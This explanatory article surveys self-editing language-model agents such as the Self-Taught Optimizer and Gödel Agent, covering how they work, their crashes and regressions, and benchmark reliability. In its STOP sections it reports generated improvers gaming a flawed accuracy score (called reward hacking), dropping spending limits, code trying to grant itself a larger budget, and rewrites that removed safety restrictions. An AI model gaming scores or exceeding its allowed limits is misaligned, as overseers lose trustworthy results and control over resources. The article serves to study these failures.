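# Crashes, regressions and gains in AI agents that rewrite their own code

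## Agents that can rewrite their own code

A self-editing agent is a program that changes its own source code, tests the changed version and repeats. Since 2023 researchers have built several such agents around large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT. The best known are the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), Gödel Agent (2024), the Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA (2025), and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). The best version an agent produces usually scores higher on a test than the version it started from, but agents also produce versions that score lower, stop with an error or can no longer edit anything.

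### The model and its scaffold

An agent of this kind has two parts. One is the language model itself: billions of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed, and which turn a piece of text into a likely continuation. The other is an ordinary program around the model, which decides what text goes in and what happens with the text that comes out. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this second part the scaffold and count four things in it: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Other writers call it a harness. A very small scaffold in the programming language Python might look like this:

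```python
1  PROMPT = "You are a coding agent. Use the tools to do the task."
2  TOOLS = {"bash": run_bash, "edit": edit_file}
3  def solve(task):
4      history = [PROMPT, task]
5      for step in range(50):
6          reply = call_model(history)        # the weights sit behind this call
7          if reply.done: return reply.answer
8          result = TOOLS[reply.tool](reply.args)
9          history = history + [reply, result]
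10     return None                            # out of steps
```

On each pass, the model receives the full history and asks to use a tool, for example to run a command or change a file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

A self-edit can change any of these ten lines. It can reword the prompt, add a tool, shorten the memory, or call the model three times and pick the best reply. It does not change the weights of the model behind line 6, which in most of the experiments are on a company's server that the agent reaches only over a network. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) called the program their system improved "scaffolding". Because the model's weights did not change, they stressed that they had not built full recursive self-improvement, the older idea of a machine that improves every part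 of itself.

The sketch becomes a self-editing agent when someone calls `solve` on a folder containing the ten lines above, with a task such as "the agent in this folder failed these problems; improve its code". Self-improvement is then a programming task, which is how *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the program an agent is working on from changes to the agent itself. Changes to the agent have longer-lasting effects, because a bad patch to line 9 damages every task the agent takes on afterwards, including repairing line 9.

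### From proof to test

The idea of a self-rewriting program is much older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave it its strictest form, a theoretical design for a program that may replace any part of its own code, but only after proving that the replacement will help.

The machine starts with two subroutines. One deals with the outside world, by whatever method its builders chose. The other searches for proofs. It generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof about that rewrite, and it reasons from axioms that its builders have written into the initial code. These axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, what the builders know about the environment, the initial program itself and the machine's utility, which in the standard case is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The search ends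 when the machine proves a statement of this form:

```
utility(run the rewrite now)  >  utility(keep the present code and go on searching)
```

Then it runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The "go on searching" side of the inequality includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the proof succeeds only if acting now beats waiting for something better. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck on a merely local improvement, provided its axioms are consistent. The left side counts all future reward, including the effects of any changes the rewritten program later makes to itself. He argues that this prevents destructive later changes, because the machine must prove that the first change is good given all the changes that follow from it.

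However, the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Some true statements have no proof in a given set of axioms, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. Some improvements are easy to prove. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is plainly worth a moment's work, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of making or skipping the change.

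It is rarely easy to prove that an edit will improve a language-model agent. If an edit adds a tool that runs a project's tests, for example, its effect depends on how billions of weights respond to the tool's description, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, and point out that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Zelikman and colleagues likewise did not try to prove that their system's changes were optimal. These systems instead run an edited version on a set of tasks and measure its score.

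This was partly a return to an earlier method. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber worked with the success-story algorithm, which periodically undid self-modifications that had not increased the rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring results does not necessarily favour the changes that are provably best. Researchers in the 1990s also lacked a good source of edits to test. Ren and colleagues note that older systems had to search through something close to machine code, or through raw network weights, whereas a language model proposes changes that already look like sensible programming.

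A tested edit can be wrong in ways a sound proof would have ruled out. The test covers a limited number of tasks, and as Zhou and colleagues observe, even a passing test checks only selected behaviour. The score also varies from run to run because the model's replies do. The most important gap is that a benchmark measures how well a version solves tasks now, while the Gödel machine's proof also covers the changes that version will make later. To bridge this gap, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher score on coding tasks indicates a better ability to modify oneself. That is plausible when the agent's job is coding, but much less obvious when the test consists of mathematics questions.

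### Four ways an edit can go wrong

The version that makes an edit is called the parent, and the resulting version the child. Four bad outcomes recur in the experiments, and each can result from a one-line change to the sketch above.

A crash is an edit after which the program stops with an error and does not continue.

```python
result = TOOLS[reply.tool](reply.arg)      # line 8; the field's name is "args"
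```

Python does not check such names in advance, so the file loads normally and the error appears only when the model first calls a tool. In a branch that rarely runs, the same mistake could go unnoticed through an entire test. If the agent edited a copy of itself, the parent is still available for another attempt, but if it edited the running program, the whole run may end.

An agent loses its editing ability when an edit leaves it unable to change a codebase. It may still run, but it cannot improve itself further.

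```python
TOOLS = {"read": read_file}                # line 2, "simplified"
```

A child agent that has lost the ability to edit files can still start, read files and return answers. It would score zero on a coding benchmark where every task requires changing a file. Its score on a benchmark of mathematics questions might not change, and nobody would notice the loss until someone next asked it for an edit.

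A regression is an edit after which the agent runs but scores lower than the version it came from.

```python
history = (history + [reply, result])[-4:] # line 9, keeps only the last four items
```

Shortening the input is a reasonable way to cut costs. But the list begins with the prompt and the task, and both are gone after the second step, so the model does the rest of its work without seeing the assignment.

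A temporary drop is a regression that later edits make good.

```python
history = [PROMPT, task] + (history[2:] + [reply, result])[-4:]
```

This version keeps the savings and restores the task. If the three versions scored 44%, 36% and 50%, the middle one would be a regression from its parent that turned out to be temporary. At the time, nobody could have known the drop was temporary. A system that discards every child that scores below its parent would have discarded the 36% version, and with it this path to 50%.

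### Code that is the agent's own

Unlike an agent working on someone else's project, an agent that edits the program it is running on has to consider what it is, at least in a practical sense, because its next action runs through the code it has just changed.

The Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its own initial program, and a special instruction lets it read parts of its current storage and use what it reads as established fact. Schmidhuber called the machine "conscious" or "self-aware", in the technical sense that it can inspect and change all of its own behaviour. A language model has no such axioms. It receives its scaffold's source code as text in a prompt, like any other file, and a line like `def solve(task):` does not show that the function is the one now calling the model. The prompt may state this, or the model may infer it from a folder name or a tool it recognises.

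An agent's "own code" can also mean several things at once: the files on disk, the program already loaded into the computer's memory, and perhaps a copy in another folder that will become the next version. Suppose an agent corrects its `edit_file` function on disk and then tries the tool. Python loaded the old function when the program started, so the tool behaves as before. An agent that loses track of the difference may conclude that its correction failed and change the function again, instead of restarting or testing the new file in a separate process. Runtime patching (also called monkey patching) replaces a function in the memory of a running program without a restart, so the change takes effect at the next call, along with any mistake in it.

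*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-awareness" to mean only the ability to read one's own code and files, and disclaims any philosophical meaning. The paper leaves open whether the model understands that it is part of the code being modified or improves that code as an outside observer would. An agent's behaviour can give some evidence on this without a theory of consciousness, since the effects are visible when an agent confuses its own tools with the task's files.

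### The tests, and how far to trust a score

Five tests account for most of the scores in the experiments.

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent must change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. SWE-bench, the project behind the original and larger collection, made this subset with OpenAI, and human annotators checked that each task was clear and solvable.
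- Polyglot, which the programmer Paul Gauthier uses to evaluate his coding assistant Aider, has tasks in several languages, among them C++, Rust and Python. Most of them ask for a solution from scratch in a single file.
- LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests along with their dates, so that testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data.
- MGSM consists of school-level mathematics word problems in ten languages besides English.
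- Learning parity with noise is a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones. Each string has a label that records whether the ones at certain hidden positions add up to an odd or an even number. Some labels are wrong, and a program must work out the right labels for new strings.

Researchers ran most of these experiments before OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), the company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that solutions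 had leaked into companies' training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI later reported that the leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A SWE-bench score from 2025 is therefore a poor measure of an agent's absolute ability, but it is useful for comparing versions within one experiment. Parent and child call the same frozen model and face the same flawed tasks, so a leaked solution is available to both. An edit might still help the model recall a memorised solution, but the difference between two versions' scores is more reliable than either score alone.

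Even that difference needs a margin of error. If an agent solves a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error of that proportion, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

```
standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

For 50 tasks and a success rate of 44%, the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily lie between 30% and 58%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, so with 200 tasks it is 3.5 points. For the difference between two versions, each tested on its own 50 tasks, the error is about 10 points, so the hypothetical fall from 44% to 36% above might be due to chance. When both versions take the same 50 tasks, the error is usually somewhat smaller, because some tasks are easy or hard for both.

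Picking the best of many versions by test score overstates the improvement, because the highest score is partly luck. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 44% and each is tested on its own random 50 tasks, the highest score will average about 57%. That looks like a gain of 13 points, even though the edits didn't change the success rate.

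## 2023: the Self-Taught Optimizer improves its own improver

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, starts from a 22-line Python function that asks a language model to improve a piece of code. Zelikman and colleagues call this function an improver. It can take any program as input, including its own source code, and STOP runs the improver on itself several times in a row. The 2023 experiments used small algorithmic puzzles, mostly with GPT-4 as the model.

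### The seed improver and the update

The researchers wrote the first improver, the seed, by hand. It takes a program, a utility that scores programs, and a model. Without the wording of the prompt it looks like this:

```python
def improve(program, utility, model):
    prompt = "Improve this: " + program + " Scored by: " + utility.text
    candidates = model.ask(prompt, replies=n)   # several independent attempts
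    return max(candidates, key=utility)         # the best of the new ones
```

The prompt includes a request for a "novel and non-trivial" improvement and the source code of the scoring function, so the model can see how its work will be scored. The improver then scores every reply and returns the highest-scoring one.

The last line compares the new candidates with each other but not with the original program. If they are all worse than the original, the function still returns the best of them. An earlier draft of the seed kept the original as a fallback, but only when every candidate scored zero.

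To improve the improver, STOP needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues give the improver other programs to work on and average the scores of the programs it returns. They call this average the meta-utility.

```
meta-utility(I)  =  average over tasks (u, s) of  u( I(u, s, L) )
```

Here I is the improver, L is the language model, and each task pairs a utility u with a starting program s. One round of self-improvement is then a single line:

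```
I(t)  =  I(t−1) applied to its own source, with the meta-utility as the score
```

Suppose the only task is to improve a program that solves the parity puzzle. In round one, the seed sends its own 22 lines to GPT-4 and gets back, say, six rewritten improvers. Because GPT-4's replies vary, STOP has each rewrite improve the parity solver five times and averages the results. The rewrite with the highest average becomes I(1). In round two, I(1) replaces the seed and searches with whatever strategy it now contains.

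Every test of a candidate improver therefore triggers more GPT-4 calls, and a round took about 3,000 of them. The scoring code catches errors, so a candidate that crashes gets a low score, and the run continues as long as some other candidate works. When GPT-4 rewrites the improver, its prompt contains a template with the task and solution left blank, so it cannot tune the improver to the parity task.

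### Good at improving other programs, good at improving itself

STOP chooses the improver that does best at improving other programs, then uses it on itself. The researchers present this as a bet that an improver good at downstream work is probably good scaffolding in general, and so probably good at self-improvement.

A parity solver is a short numerical routine, while an improver is a longer program containing prompts with blanks for other people's code, so a strategy that works well on one may work badly on the other. Suppose improver A raises the parity solver to 60%, and an improver rewritten by A raises it to 65%. Improver B raises the solver to 63%, but the improvers B writes reach only 58%. STOP would keep B because its own score is higher. The Gödel machine's proof would have had to account for the results of the later improvers as well.

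Zelikman and colleagues also describe a score that counts an improver's work on other improvers. With probability λ, the improver works on an ordinary task, and the result is the score. Otherwise, it improves an improver, and the process repeats with the new one. The process uses an improver 1/λ times on average before producing a score. With λ = 1/4, a quarter of the weight falls on direct work and the rest on chains of self-improvement of various lengths. The definition is recursive, but the process always ends. This score takes more computation than the plain meta-utility, which the experiments use.

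A further gap lies between the tasks in the test and all the tasks one might care about. The paper proves a bound on it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average of every improver up to l characters long lies within ε of its true average, where

```
ε = √( ( l × ln k + ln(1/δ) ) / n )
```

with k possible characters and n independently drawn tasks. For a 1,000-character program, 128 possible characters and δ = 0.05, five tasks give ε ≈ 31, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. Getting ε down to 0.1 would take roughly 485,000 tasks. This is a worst-case guarantee and the real gap is surely smaller, but at the size of these experiments the theorem offers no protection. Only a fresh test does.

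### Parity results with three models

Each parity puzzle used strings of ten bits. A solver received 100 labelled strings, about 5% mislabelled, and had to label 20 new ones within a time limit. Random guessing gets half of them right. During self-improvement, the utility was a solver's average accuracy over 20 puzzles. The researchers then tested the finished improvers on 50 puzzles not used in the search.

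Across five runs of the whole procedure with GPT-4, the average score on the held-out puzzles started at about 61% for the seed and rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Scores in individual runs did not always rise, partly for the reason above and partly because the model's replies are random.

The paper also tests two hand-written baselines with GPT-4, each over ten runs. One asks for a single improvement and never scores it. It reached 57.7% when its code ran and 49.6% with errors included, which suggests that about one attempt in seven failed outright if an error counts as zero. The other baseline uses every call it is allowed, keeps the best candidate and repeats. It reached 64.2%, so simply using all the calls was enough to gain about three points over the seed.

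Only three of 25 runs (12%) with GPT-3.5, the smaller model behind the early ChatGPT, gained at least 3%, and the average score fell. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, but most runs clearly improved little or got worse. The seed improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%). Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mostly to GPT-4 more often writing elaborate solvers that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data.

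Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, also declined on average, though more slowly. It was poor at improving the parity solver, but many of its edits to the improver were small and mostly harmless, such as rewording a prompt, improving documentation, or storing results to avoid repeating a calculation.

These 2023 results come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the success and failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down gpt-4-0314, the GPT-4 version used in the main experiment, on 26 March 2026, so nobody can repeat that experiment through OpenAI's public service. The experiment's design remains more relevant. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 22% tested the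 results of two or more complete reruns. STOP had five complete reruns with one model and 25 with another.

### What the edits contained

GPT-4's rewrites mostly replaced the seed's one-shot search with a better-known search method. The most common was beam search, which keeps the few best attempts and extends each of them. Another was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, though less often as the search goes on, so it can get through a temporary drop in quality.

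Genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate a population of candidates, were popular but often had little chance of working. Many mutated code by changing random characters, or joined the first half of one program to the second half of another. A minority asked the language model to do the combining and mutating, which could work.

The edits got smaller in later rounds. In one ten-round run, the first change made the temperature, which sets how random the model's replies are, depend on how many calls remained. The second added a rule for stopping early. The improver did not start alternating between bold and cautious requests until the seventh change, and the eighth added a counter to choose between them. In other runs, most later edits refined an existing idea.

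The 51-line improver from this run adds a comparison the seed lacked. It scores the original program at the start and accepts only candidates that beat it. It also keeps a list of its three best solutions, but the printed code builds the prompt once, before the loop begins, so every request asks the model to improve the original program instead of the better ones found since. Much of the code for tracking good solutions therefore does less than it appears to. A test score cannot reveal this kind of defect, because useless code that does no harm doesn't lower the score.

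### Two ways GPT-3.5 got stuck

GPT-3.5 produced two kinds of failure that the researchers did not see with GPT-4. Both arose because improving the improver is different from improving a short program.

One edit rule that GPT-3.5 proposed was to replace strings at random, with a small probability for each line. This breaks long programs more often than short ones. If each line has a 5% chance of a replacement and any replacement breaks the program, a five-line parity solver comes through intact 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, and a 51-line improver 0.95⁵¹ ≈ 7% of the time.

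Choosing the best of six mutated copies hides the damage when the rule edits the solver, because at least one copy is almost certain to be intact. The rule therefore returns a working solver and earns a respectable meta-utility. When the rule edits the improver, the chance that all six copies are damaged is about 63%. The meta-utility tests the rule only on the solver, so the damage doesn't appear until the next round, when the rule edits its own source and returns a broken improver.

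A cruder improver among the paper's examples swapped all round brackets in a program for square ones, or the reverse, changing opening and closing brackets separately. Any program containing the targeted brackets then had mismatched pairs and would not run. The improver did no harm because it checked that each altered program was valid and kept the old one unless the score went up.

The other failure was an improver that returns its input unchanged. One misplaced variable is enough:

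```python
best = program
for c in candidates:
    if utility(c) > utility(best):
        new_best = c          # should be: best = c
return best
```

This broken improver prompts the model for candidates, scores them and then discards them all. Suppose the parity solver starts at 55%. The broken improver returns it unchanged, so the improver's meta-utility is also 55%. If the other rewritten improvers that round mostly damage the solver and score 52%, 48% and 0%, the broken one wins. Its parent scored 65% but can't be selected, because the seed improver compares only the new candidates.

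After that, the improver returns its own source unchanged in every round, so I(t+1) is identical to I(t). In the terms of the previous section, the agent has lost its ability to edit but still runs and earns a middling score. On a chart, its score is a flat line, which looks like a system that can't find further improvements.

A check against the parent's score would have rejected this child. STOP has no such check by default, and it keeps only one improver at a time, so it has no earlier version to go back to. Zelikman and colleagues list both weaknesses, noting that any single attempt may make things worse, which can lead to further decline, and that some approaches may do better with a population of improvers.

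### Five other tasks

To test whether the improver had learned more than tricks for parity, the researchers took one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs, after four rounds, and applied it without further changes to five new tasks. For each task, the table gives the average scores of the starting program, the versions produced by the seed improver, and the versions produced by the improved one.

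| Task | Start | Seed | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a string at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assign facilities to locations, with preferences | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT: find true/false values that satisfy a set of conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut: split a network so that the most links cross the divide | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without mislabelled examples | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

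The improved version won on all five tasks, though only barely on the assignment problem. It was chosen as one of the better improvers by its parity score. The five tasks had no part in that choice, so it doesn't inflate these numbers, but the table describes a good improver rather than a typical one.

This improver's code requests candidates from the model at three temperatures (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), stores scores to avoid repeated tests, and returns the best candidate. Another line adjusts the temperatures according to the scores, but it has no effect because the loop already has its list of values. The improver makes three batches of requests instead of the seed's one, so it can draw three times as many candidates.

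More draws help most when a program's score is all or nothing. In the 3SAT test, a single error or timeout gives the whole program a zero, so the seed average of 21.2% probably mixes many zeros with a few good scores. Drawing three times as many programs could account for much of the jump to 75.1%. The spread of temperatures may also have helped, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

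GPT-4 discovered without help that the budget allows more attempts, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than finding a better way to reason about code. The transfer test compares the improved improver only with the seed. The greedy baseline from the parity experiment, which uses its whole budget, would be the natural control.

Chen and colleagues criticize the field more generally for treating a higher final score as evidence of a better improver, when it shows only that the product is better. They ask for a swap test, which starts the old and new improvers from the same program with the same budget and compares what they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, they found that four had done this. STOP's transfer test gives both improvers the same starting programs and limits, which is more than most studies do, although the seed improver left much of its allowance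 unused. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds the idea into its scoring by holding the improving agent fixed and measuring how much better the agents it generates become.

All five tasks in the transfer test are ordinary puzzles, so the test doesn't measure whether the new improver is better than the seed at writing improvers.

### An accuracy above 1000%

STOP's scores could also be plain wrong. The first version of the parity utility computed accuracy in one line with numpy, Python's standard numerical library:

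```python
acc = np.sum(predictions == labels) / n_test
```

This works if both arrays are simple lists of 20 values. Some improved programs returned their predictions in a different shape, and the reported accuracy went above 1000%.

If a program returns its predictions as a column of 20 values instead of a flat list, numpy compares every prediction with every label. That makes 400 comparisons, but the line above still divides by 20. Suppose 12 of the 20 true labels are 0 and the program answers 0 every time. Its real accuracy is 60%, but the line counts 20 × 12 = 240 matches and reports 1200%. No error appears, and a program that ignores its input scores higher than one that gets every label right and scores 100%.

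The model need not have noticed the flaw. A change in array shape is an ordinary side effect of rewriting numerical code, and the selection step keeps whatever scores highest. Zelikman and colleagues class this as reward hacking, the usual term for gaming a score. Their published utility flattens both arrays before comparing them.

### Spending limits that vanished in rewriting

Because each round is expensive, Zelikman and colleagues capped how often an improver could call the model, how many replies it could request per call and how often it could run the utility. They typically allowed six calls of up to six replies each, and limited utility runs to 6 × 6 + 1 = 37.

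At first they wrote these limits into the seed's prompt. But the prompt was part of the improver's source, which the improver could edit, and later versions often lacked the limits. The stated reason was "simplification", which is plausible, since a sentence about budgets looks like clutter to a programmer told to raise a score.

Selection also worked against the limits. Nothing strictly enforced them, though most generated programs stayed within them at the start. Programs that exceeded the limits could try more candidates, and the best of 60 attempts usually beats the best of 36, so they scored higher and the improver chose them. Even if the model had respected the limits nearly every time, the improver would still have ended up choosing programs that exceeded them.

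The researchers responded by moving the limits into the description of the utility, which self-edits do not change, and by having the model and utility objects enforce them. They note that the model may give less attention to limits kept apart from the code. Even with enforcement, at least one proposed improver contained code meant to give itself a larger allowance. In a separate test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each wrote 10,000 improved versions of the seed, and under 1% of them dropped a safety restriction.

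## 2024: Gödel Agent patches its code while running

Gödel Agent replaces functions in the memory of its own running process, including the function that decides what to replace next, so a bad edit can damage the program that is running the experiment. STOP kept its improvers as text and started each new version afresh, so a bad rewrite could spoil a round but not damage that program. Yin and colleagues released Gödel Agent in 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. They tested the agent on mathematics, reading and science questions, and ran it 100 times on one test to count how often its edits went wrong.

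### Reading and replacing functions in memory

Two functions do most of the work. `solver` answers a question. `evolve` is the improvement function: it asks a language model what to do next, given the agent's code and recent results, and carries out the reply. One round can turn both into new versions:

```
new solver, new evolve  =  evolve(solver, evolve, score of solver, goal)
```

Gödel Agent scores only the solver, so it has no direct measure of a new `evolve`. A worse `evolve` shows up only later, if the solvers it writes stop getting better. STOP, by contrast, judged a new improver by the programs it produced.

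The model chooses among four basic actions: reading the agent's current code, testing the solver, replacing code, and calling `evolve` again. It can also run Python or shell commands, call another language model, and write out an analysis before acting. A goal prompt tells the model that it is an object named `self_evolving_agent` inside a running Python process. It must check its imports before changing code, leave every function's interface alone, and restore the original state if a bug persists. Yin and colleagues wanted to remove human design choices, but the prompt still suggests techniques, such as having several model instances debate and giving them different roles.

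To read its code, the agent looks through Python's local and global variables, where a running program keeps its functions and classes (the paper's "self-awareness"). To change a function, the agent has the model write a new version as text and loads it by runtime patching, which takes one line of Python:

```python
exec(new_source, vars(agent_module))   # defines a new "solver" under the old name
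```

Python compiles the text and stores the result under the name `solver`, replacing the old function. The file on disk doesn't change, so the new code is lost if the process stops, unless the agent has saved a copy.

### Why the main function calls itself

A Python function that is already running keeps the code it started with. If `evolve` were one long loop, the agent could patch it and never use the patch. Gödel Agent gets around this with recursion: each round leads to a fresh call of `evolve`, and Python looks up the name at the moment of the call. A simplified version looks like this:

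```python
class Agent:
    def evolve(self):
        actions = self.ask_model()      # what should change next?
        for a in actions:
            self.run(a)                 # may replace solver, or evolve itself
        self.evolve()                   # the next round
```

(In the real agent, the call that starts the next round is one of the actions the model picks. The sketch puts it on the last line so that it is easier to follow.)

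Suppose that in round 7 the model notices that its lists of actions often contain the same test twice. It writes a tidier main function and patches it in:

```python
def evolve(self):
    actions = remove_repeats(self.ask_model())
    for a in actions:
        self.run(a)

Agent.evolve = evolve
```

Round 7 is still running the old code, whose last line calls `self.evolve()`. Python finds the new function, so round 8 runs without the repeated tests, as the model intended, and may produce the best solver so far. But the new function lacks the line that starts another round, so round 8 returns to round 7, which has nothing left to do and returns to round 6, and so on back to the start. The program then ends without an error message. The solver still works, but the agent can no longer edit its code.

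A short loop outside the agent that called `agent.evolve()` repeatedly would prevent this accident, because a forgotten last line would do no harm. New versions would still take effect at the next call. But the agent would have to be barred from rewriting the loop, which goes against the aim of an agent that can change everything.

### What error handling can catch

Gödel Agent wraps its actions in an error handler, so that a faulty edit need not crash it. If an action fails, the agent skips the rest of that round's actions and passes the error message on to the next round:

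```python
for a in actions:
    try:
        self.run(a)
    except Exception as error:
        self.history.append(error)      # the model reads this next round
        break
```

If a new solver has a missing bracket, Python can't compile it and the old solver stays in place. If the new solver uses a library that hasn't been imported, the patch goes in and the error appears when the agent tests it. The model then reads the error message and can add the import. Without the error handler, either mistake would crash the agent.

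The handler reacts only to errors that Python raises. It misses wrong answers, a missing last line and a loop that never finishes, because none of these raises an error. The handler is also part of the code the agent may rewrite, so an edit can remove it. New code can also keep errors from reaching the handler. For example, one solver that the agent wrote for MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, catches every exception itself and returns the error text as its result.

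Yin and colleagues measured how much the handler matters by removing each of the four extra features in turn and letting the agent improve itself on MGSM.

| Version of the agent | Final accuracy on MGSM |
|---|---|
| All four features | 64.2% |
| Without the ready-made call to a language model | 60.4% |
| Without the ready-made tool for running code | 57.1% |
| Without thinking before acting | 50.8% |
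| Without error handling | 49.4% |

Removing the error handler lowered the score the most, by 14.8 points to 49.4%. That is still well above the 28.0% that the paper lists for the starting method, so the agent seems to have made useful edits before errors interfered, or despite them.

In the "thinking" step, the model writes an analysis before it patches any code. In one printed example, the solver had scored 45% on the practice questions. The model listed three likely causes of the errors: the solver forced every answer into an integer, sometimes skipped reasoning steps, and had trouble with the wording of problems in languages other than English. It proposed translating every problem into English first. Without the thinking step, the model starts rewriting code with less information about what is wrong.

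The paper calls the two smaller effects minimal because the agent can write these basic functions for itself. But with 800 test questions, the 95% margin of error on each score is about 3.4 points, so chance could explain the 3.8-point loss but probably not the 7.1-point loss. These margins also leave out variation between runs of the agent.

### One hundred runs on MGSM

The robustness test consisted of 100 separate optimisation runs on MGSM. Each started from a chain-of-thought solver, which prompts the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering.

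| What happened in the run | Share of the 100 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped unexpectedly | 4% |
| The score fell at some point during the run | 92% |
| The final solver was worse than the starting one | 14% |

The percentages add up to 110, so some runs must appear in more than one row. A run whose score fell in round 5 and recovered by round 9 counts only towards the 92%. A run whose score fell and never got back to its starting level counts towards both the 92% and the 14%.

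These are also shares of complete runs and not of edits, which makes a large difference for the 92%. The appendix describes a complete run as 30 rounds of self-improvement. If the 100 runs were that long and each round had the same independent chance of a fall, a chance of just 8% per round would be enough, because

```
1 − 0.92³⁰  ≈  0.92
```

The same calculation for unexpected stops gives roughly one round in 700. These figures could come from an agent that rarely damages itself in any given round or from one that often does but recovers, so they don't show what share of edits were bad.

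Some of the drops may not be due to edits. The practice set had 128 questions, so at a success rate of 45% the standard error is about 4.4 points. Even an unchanged solver would almost certainly score lower than before at some point in 30 tests. A "temporary drop" in this experiment is therefore a fall in the measured score, and doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had made itself worse.

The 4% figure is more clearly about self-editing. Yin and colleagues report that these stops typically happened when the agent modified its own improvement module and then could not continue optimising. The count includes both crashes and quiet endings like the one in the example above, without separating them. With four cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The figure was also measured with the agent's error handler switched on.

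The 14% figure is the most worrying, because the agent started with a working solver and could have kept it. Yin and colleagues write on the project page that improvements are kept and regressions are "rolled back", but the published algorithm contains no such rule. Its update step replaces the old code with the new code whatever the score. The model may choose to restore an earlier version, and the goal prompt encourages it to backtrack when a bug persists. An automatic rule that kept the best-scoring solver would still produce some bad outcomes, because a poor solver can get a lucky score, but probably far fewer than one in seven.

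The model often recovered, but not reliably: 86 of the 100 runs finished no worse than they began. The paper acknowledges that the agent is not yet stable enough and that accumulated errors can prevent further improvement.

### Better code or a stronger model

The 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o made the edits. In the main experiment, the solvers the agent wrote had to use GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model, and had no internet access. A second version of the experiment removed these limits.

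The table compares both versions with the chain-of-thought starting method, the best of seven human-designed agents, and Meta Agent Search, in which a language model designs new agents by a fixed procedure. Besides MGSM, the tests are DROP (reading comprehension, scored with partial credit), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Test | Starting method | Best designed by people | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent with GPT-3.5 | Gödel Agent without limits |
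|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM | 28.0 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

Under the same limits, Gödel Agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search only on MGSM. Its leads on MMLU and GPQA were smaller than the margins of error, about 3 points on each score. But a complete run cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

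Yin and colleagues attribute the much higher scores in the last column mainly to the agent asking stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. On MMLU, rewriting the code around GPT-3.5 added 5.5 points, and removing the limits added another 17. On GPQA the two gains were 5.7 and 20.8 points. A person could get much of the second gain by changing the model's name in one line of code. The table has no row for GPT-4o with the plain starting prompt, so it does not show whether the agent's other edits contributed anything in the unlimited version.

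That leaves the 36-point rise on MGSM with GPT-3.5 as the strongest evidence that the agent wrote better code. The winning solver is short. It asks GPT-3.5 for five answers, with instructions to explain step by step, give an integer and verify each step, then returns the most common answer. Self-consistency, one of the agents designed by people, also takes a vote among several replies but scored only 28.2%. It isn't obvious why a few instructions would add another 36 points.

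Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. The scores for the older agents are taken from the paper that introduced Meta Agent Search, and small differences in prompts or in how a program reads the answer can matter a lot on this test. The solver in the printed analysis, which made a single call and required an integer, already scored 45% on the practice questions. But in a control experiment in the appendix, 30 attempts that used the starting prompts and did not build on one another stayed at around 30%, close to the published score. The agent's rounds of feedback therefore helped, but how much of the 36 points they explain is uncertain.

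### The Game of 24

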